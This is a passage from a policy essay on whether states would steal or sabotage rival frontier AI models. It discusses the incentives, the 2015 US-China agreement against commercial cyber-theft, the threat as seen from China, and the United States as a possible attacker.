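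Chinese intelligence officers have stolen commercial technology before. Mahmood recounts how one of them, Yanjun Xu, ran a campaign from about 2013 to 2018 to get aircraft engine designs and other trade secrets from American and French companies. A US jury convicted him in 2021. He presumably wanted the designs for Chinese manufacturers, since intelligence agencies do not build aircraft engines. However, the state owns much of China's aircraft industry, while the country's leading AI developers are mostly private.

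Mahmood suggests that nationalisation would remove the barrier, because researchers could then "shop" for insights by telling the spy agencies which ones they needed. He sees state subsidies for data centres as an early step towards nationalisation, but China has not nationalised its leading developers. Even without nationalisation, an agency could share selected material with companies. A few pages describing a training method would be easier to pass on than a complete model, and easier to disguise as a company's own work.

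### Whether theft would provoke the victim

If the victim discovers a theft, it may tighten its security and speed up its research. This could leave the thief further behind than before, as happens to China in *AI 2027*. An undiscovered theft wouldn't prompt this response, so the risk depends on q, as the risk of retaliation does. The risk also matters less to a state that expects its rival to race ahead anyway.

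People playing governments in simulations seem to find theft tempting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of its AI race games. The thefts were often secret, and victims who had neglected security learned late in the game that they might have lost their lead. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players faced no sanctions after the game ended.

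The risk of theft could even discourage a race, because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that operations that take fewer resources than stealing weights, such as distillation, can also erode much of a lead. A government that accepted this argument might spend less on getting ahead, but it might instead spend more on keeping its models secret.

### Why sabotage is a different decision

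Open-weight models reduce the value of theft but not of sabotage, because a saboteur gains from its rival's loss. Instead of sabotaging a rival, a state could speed up its own work, negotiate or wait.

The penalties for theft and sabotage also differ. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, although most countries punish foreign spies under their own laws. The United Nations Charter prohibits force between states, and many governments accept that a cyberattack could count as force if it caused damage comparable to a bomb's. A missile strike on a data centre would clearly count as force. Corrupting a training run is a less certain case because it destroys no property in the ordinary sense, but Mahmood writes that such direct sabotage would be a "substantial escalation" from theft.

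Suppose that a physical attack cost $10 million and had an even chance of success, but that the victim had a 90 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and would inflict $5 billion of damage in return. The attack would pay only if the victim's loss were worth more than $9 billion to the attacker. The theft in the earlier example would break even with a gain of $1 billion, despite its much lower chance of success. Covert sabotage is less likely to bring retaliation, but it usually does less damage.

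A victim may not be able to tell whether an intruder intends theft or sabotage. Someone with control of a training server could copy the model, corrupt it or do both. A state that only meant to steal might therefore face the same response as a saboteur, particularly in a crisis.

Better protection against theft could also make sabotage more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a rival unable to spy on a project to build superintelligence might resort to military action. A government that can copy a feared system has less need to destroy it. This argument applies only to systems that a rival sees as a threat to its survival. Even a rival that stole such a system might still attack if it expected the owner to build a better one.

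### The promise of 2015

In September 2015, US president Barack Obama and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also announced a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. Brookings notes that Xi had just denied that his government stole commercial secrets.

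In *Red Line Drawn*, published in June 2016, the American security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, cites FireEye's figures of 60 break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016.

The decline began more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have started it. The timing fits better with May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, attributed the decline to those charges, his firm's exposure of the officers' unit in 2013 and the threat of sanctions shortly before the summit, according to Fortune (2016). Segal also points to Xi's campaign against corruption and his reorganisation of the armed forces, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private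 profit.

Some of the hacking may have become harder to see or moved elsewhere. A US official confirmed that attacks had become fewer but more focused, and the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

Later assessments of the agreement were mixed. CNAS (2018) found few Chinese intrusions that blatantly broke its terms, but suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to hide its involvement better. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said American officials thought China was violating the agreement, though attacks had dropped dramatically (Reuters, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). The Carnegie Endowment (2021) credits the agreement with helping to spread a wider international norm, which the G20 countries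 accepted within two months, but notes that US-China relations had since worsened.

A promise backed by a believable threat may have helped limit hacking for a few years. However, the agreement's wording would not cover most attacks on an AI laboratory.

| Operation | Would the 2015 wording forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A spy agency hacks a laboratory to give its model to a company | Yes |
| A spy agency hacks a laboratory to give its model to the armed forces | No, because the purpose is not commercial |
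| A spy recruits an engineer who describes a training method in person | No, because the theft does not use computers |
| Hackers rob a laboratory without their government's knowledge | No |
| A government corrupts a rival's training run | No, because it takes nothing |

A frontier model is useful to both companies and armies, so a state that stole one could always claim a military purpose. The China-U.S. agreement against commercial cyber-theft leaves room for that claim. American negotiators accepted this gap because they wanted to keep their own freedom to spy. Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015), in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, describe years of American efforts to get China to distinguish commercial theft from espionage, "which all countries may practice".

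### How the threat looks from China

Chinese officials say their own country is a target. In May 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spies were trying to steal technology from China's AI, semiconductor and high-end chip industries, according to Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*. The ministry complained that some staff put convenience ahead of secrecy, a criticism that critics also make of OpenAI. In July 2025 it had warned of backdoors in imported chips, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Warns of Security Risks from Bad Actor ‘Back Doors’* (2025). Ten days later, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip.

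In September 2026, Chinese minister and spy chief Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He also wrote that foreign agencies were using AI to collect trade secrets, and that China must control its own core technologies, including advanced chips (The New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*).

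The ministry names no stolen model or foreign agency in these warnings. It has publicised a specific case involving rare earths, the metals used in many electronic devices. Chinascope's *China's Ministry of State Security Warns of Espionage Threats to Rare Earths* recounts how a foreign company bribed a manager at a Chinese rare earth firm. The ministry has an interest in making the danger seem large, as American security companies do, but its fears are plausible given what American agencies have done elsewhere.

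China has also restricted some of its researchers' travel. DeepSeek staff have had to hand in their passports, which Mahmood sees as hoarding talent and a step towards state control. The restriction could equally be a precaution against foreign recruiters, though it is much harsher than the travel rules RAND's researchers recommend.

Chinese leaders also object to the idea that one country should dominate AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned, without naming the United States, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. According to Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, the state-run Global Times responded by accusing him of having commercial motives and of treating AI safety as a contest that only one side could win. Some American writing gives China grounds for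 concern. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how states might respond to a rival seeking an AI-enabled "strategic monopoly".

### The United States as the attacker

The United States would gain less from stealing a Chinese model than China would from stealing an American one. It already has better models, and Chinese developers publish many of theirs, so a stolen model would add little to what it can already use. American spies would probably learn more from unreleased military systems, Huawei's chip plans or training methods that need fewer chips.

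Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, and published in 2014 showed that the US National Security Agency had hacked servers at the headquarters of Huawei, a Chinese technology company. The US government maintains that it spies only for national security and does not pass secrets to American companies, a distinction that The Cipher Brief also draws. AI makes that distinction harder to maintain, because if the agency learned a Chinese training method, an American laboratory building models for the Pentagon could use it in commercial products too.

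The United States would gain more from sabotage than from theft. A leader seven months ahead that sets its rival back two months extends its lead to nine. Stuxnet, which many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, shows that technologically advanced countries have sabotaged weaker rivals. American-designed chips also give Washington a means of sabotage that China lacks, so China's suspicion of the H20 is reasonable even without proof of tampering.

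*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure governments that fear it will be the first to build very powerful AI and use it to dominate them. Its proposals include training models to respect other countries' sovereignty and placing internal limits on how the US government uses those models. Such limits could make theft and sabotage less attractive to US rivals, but only if the rivals could verify them.
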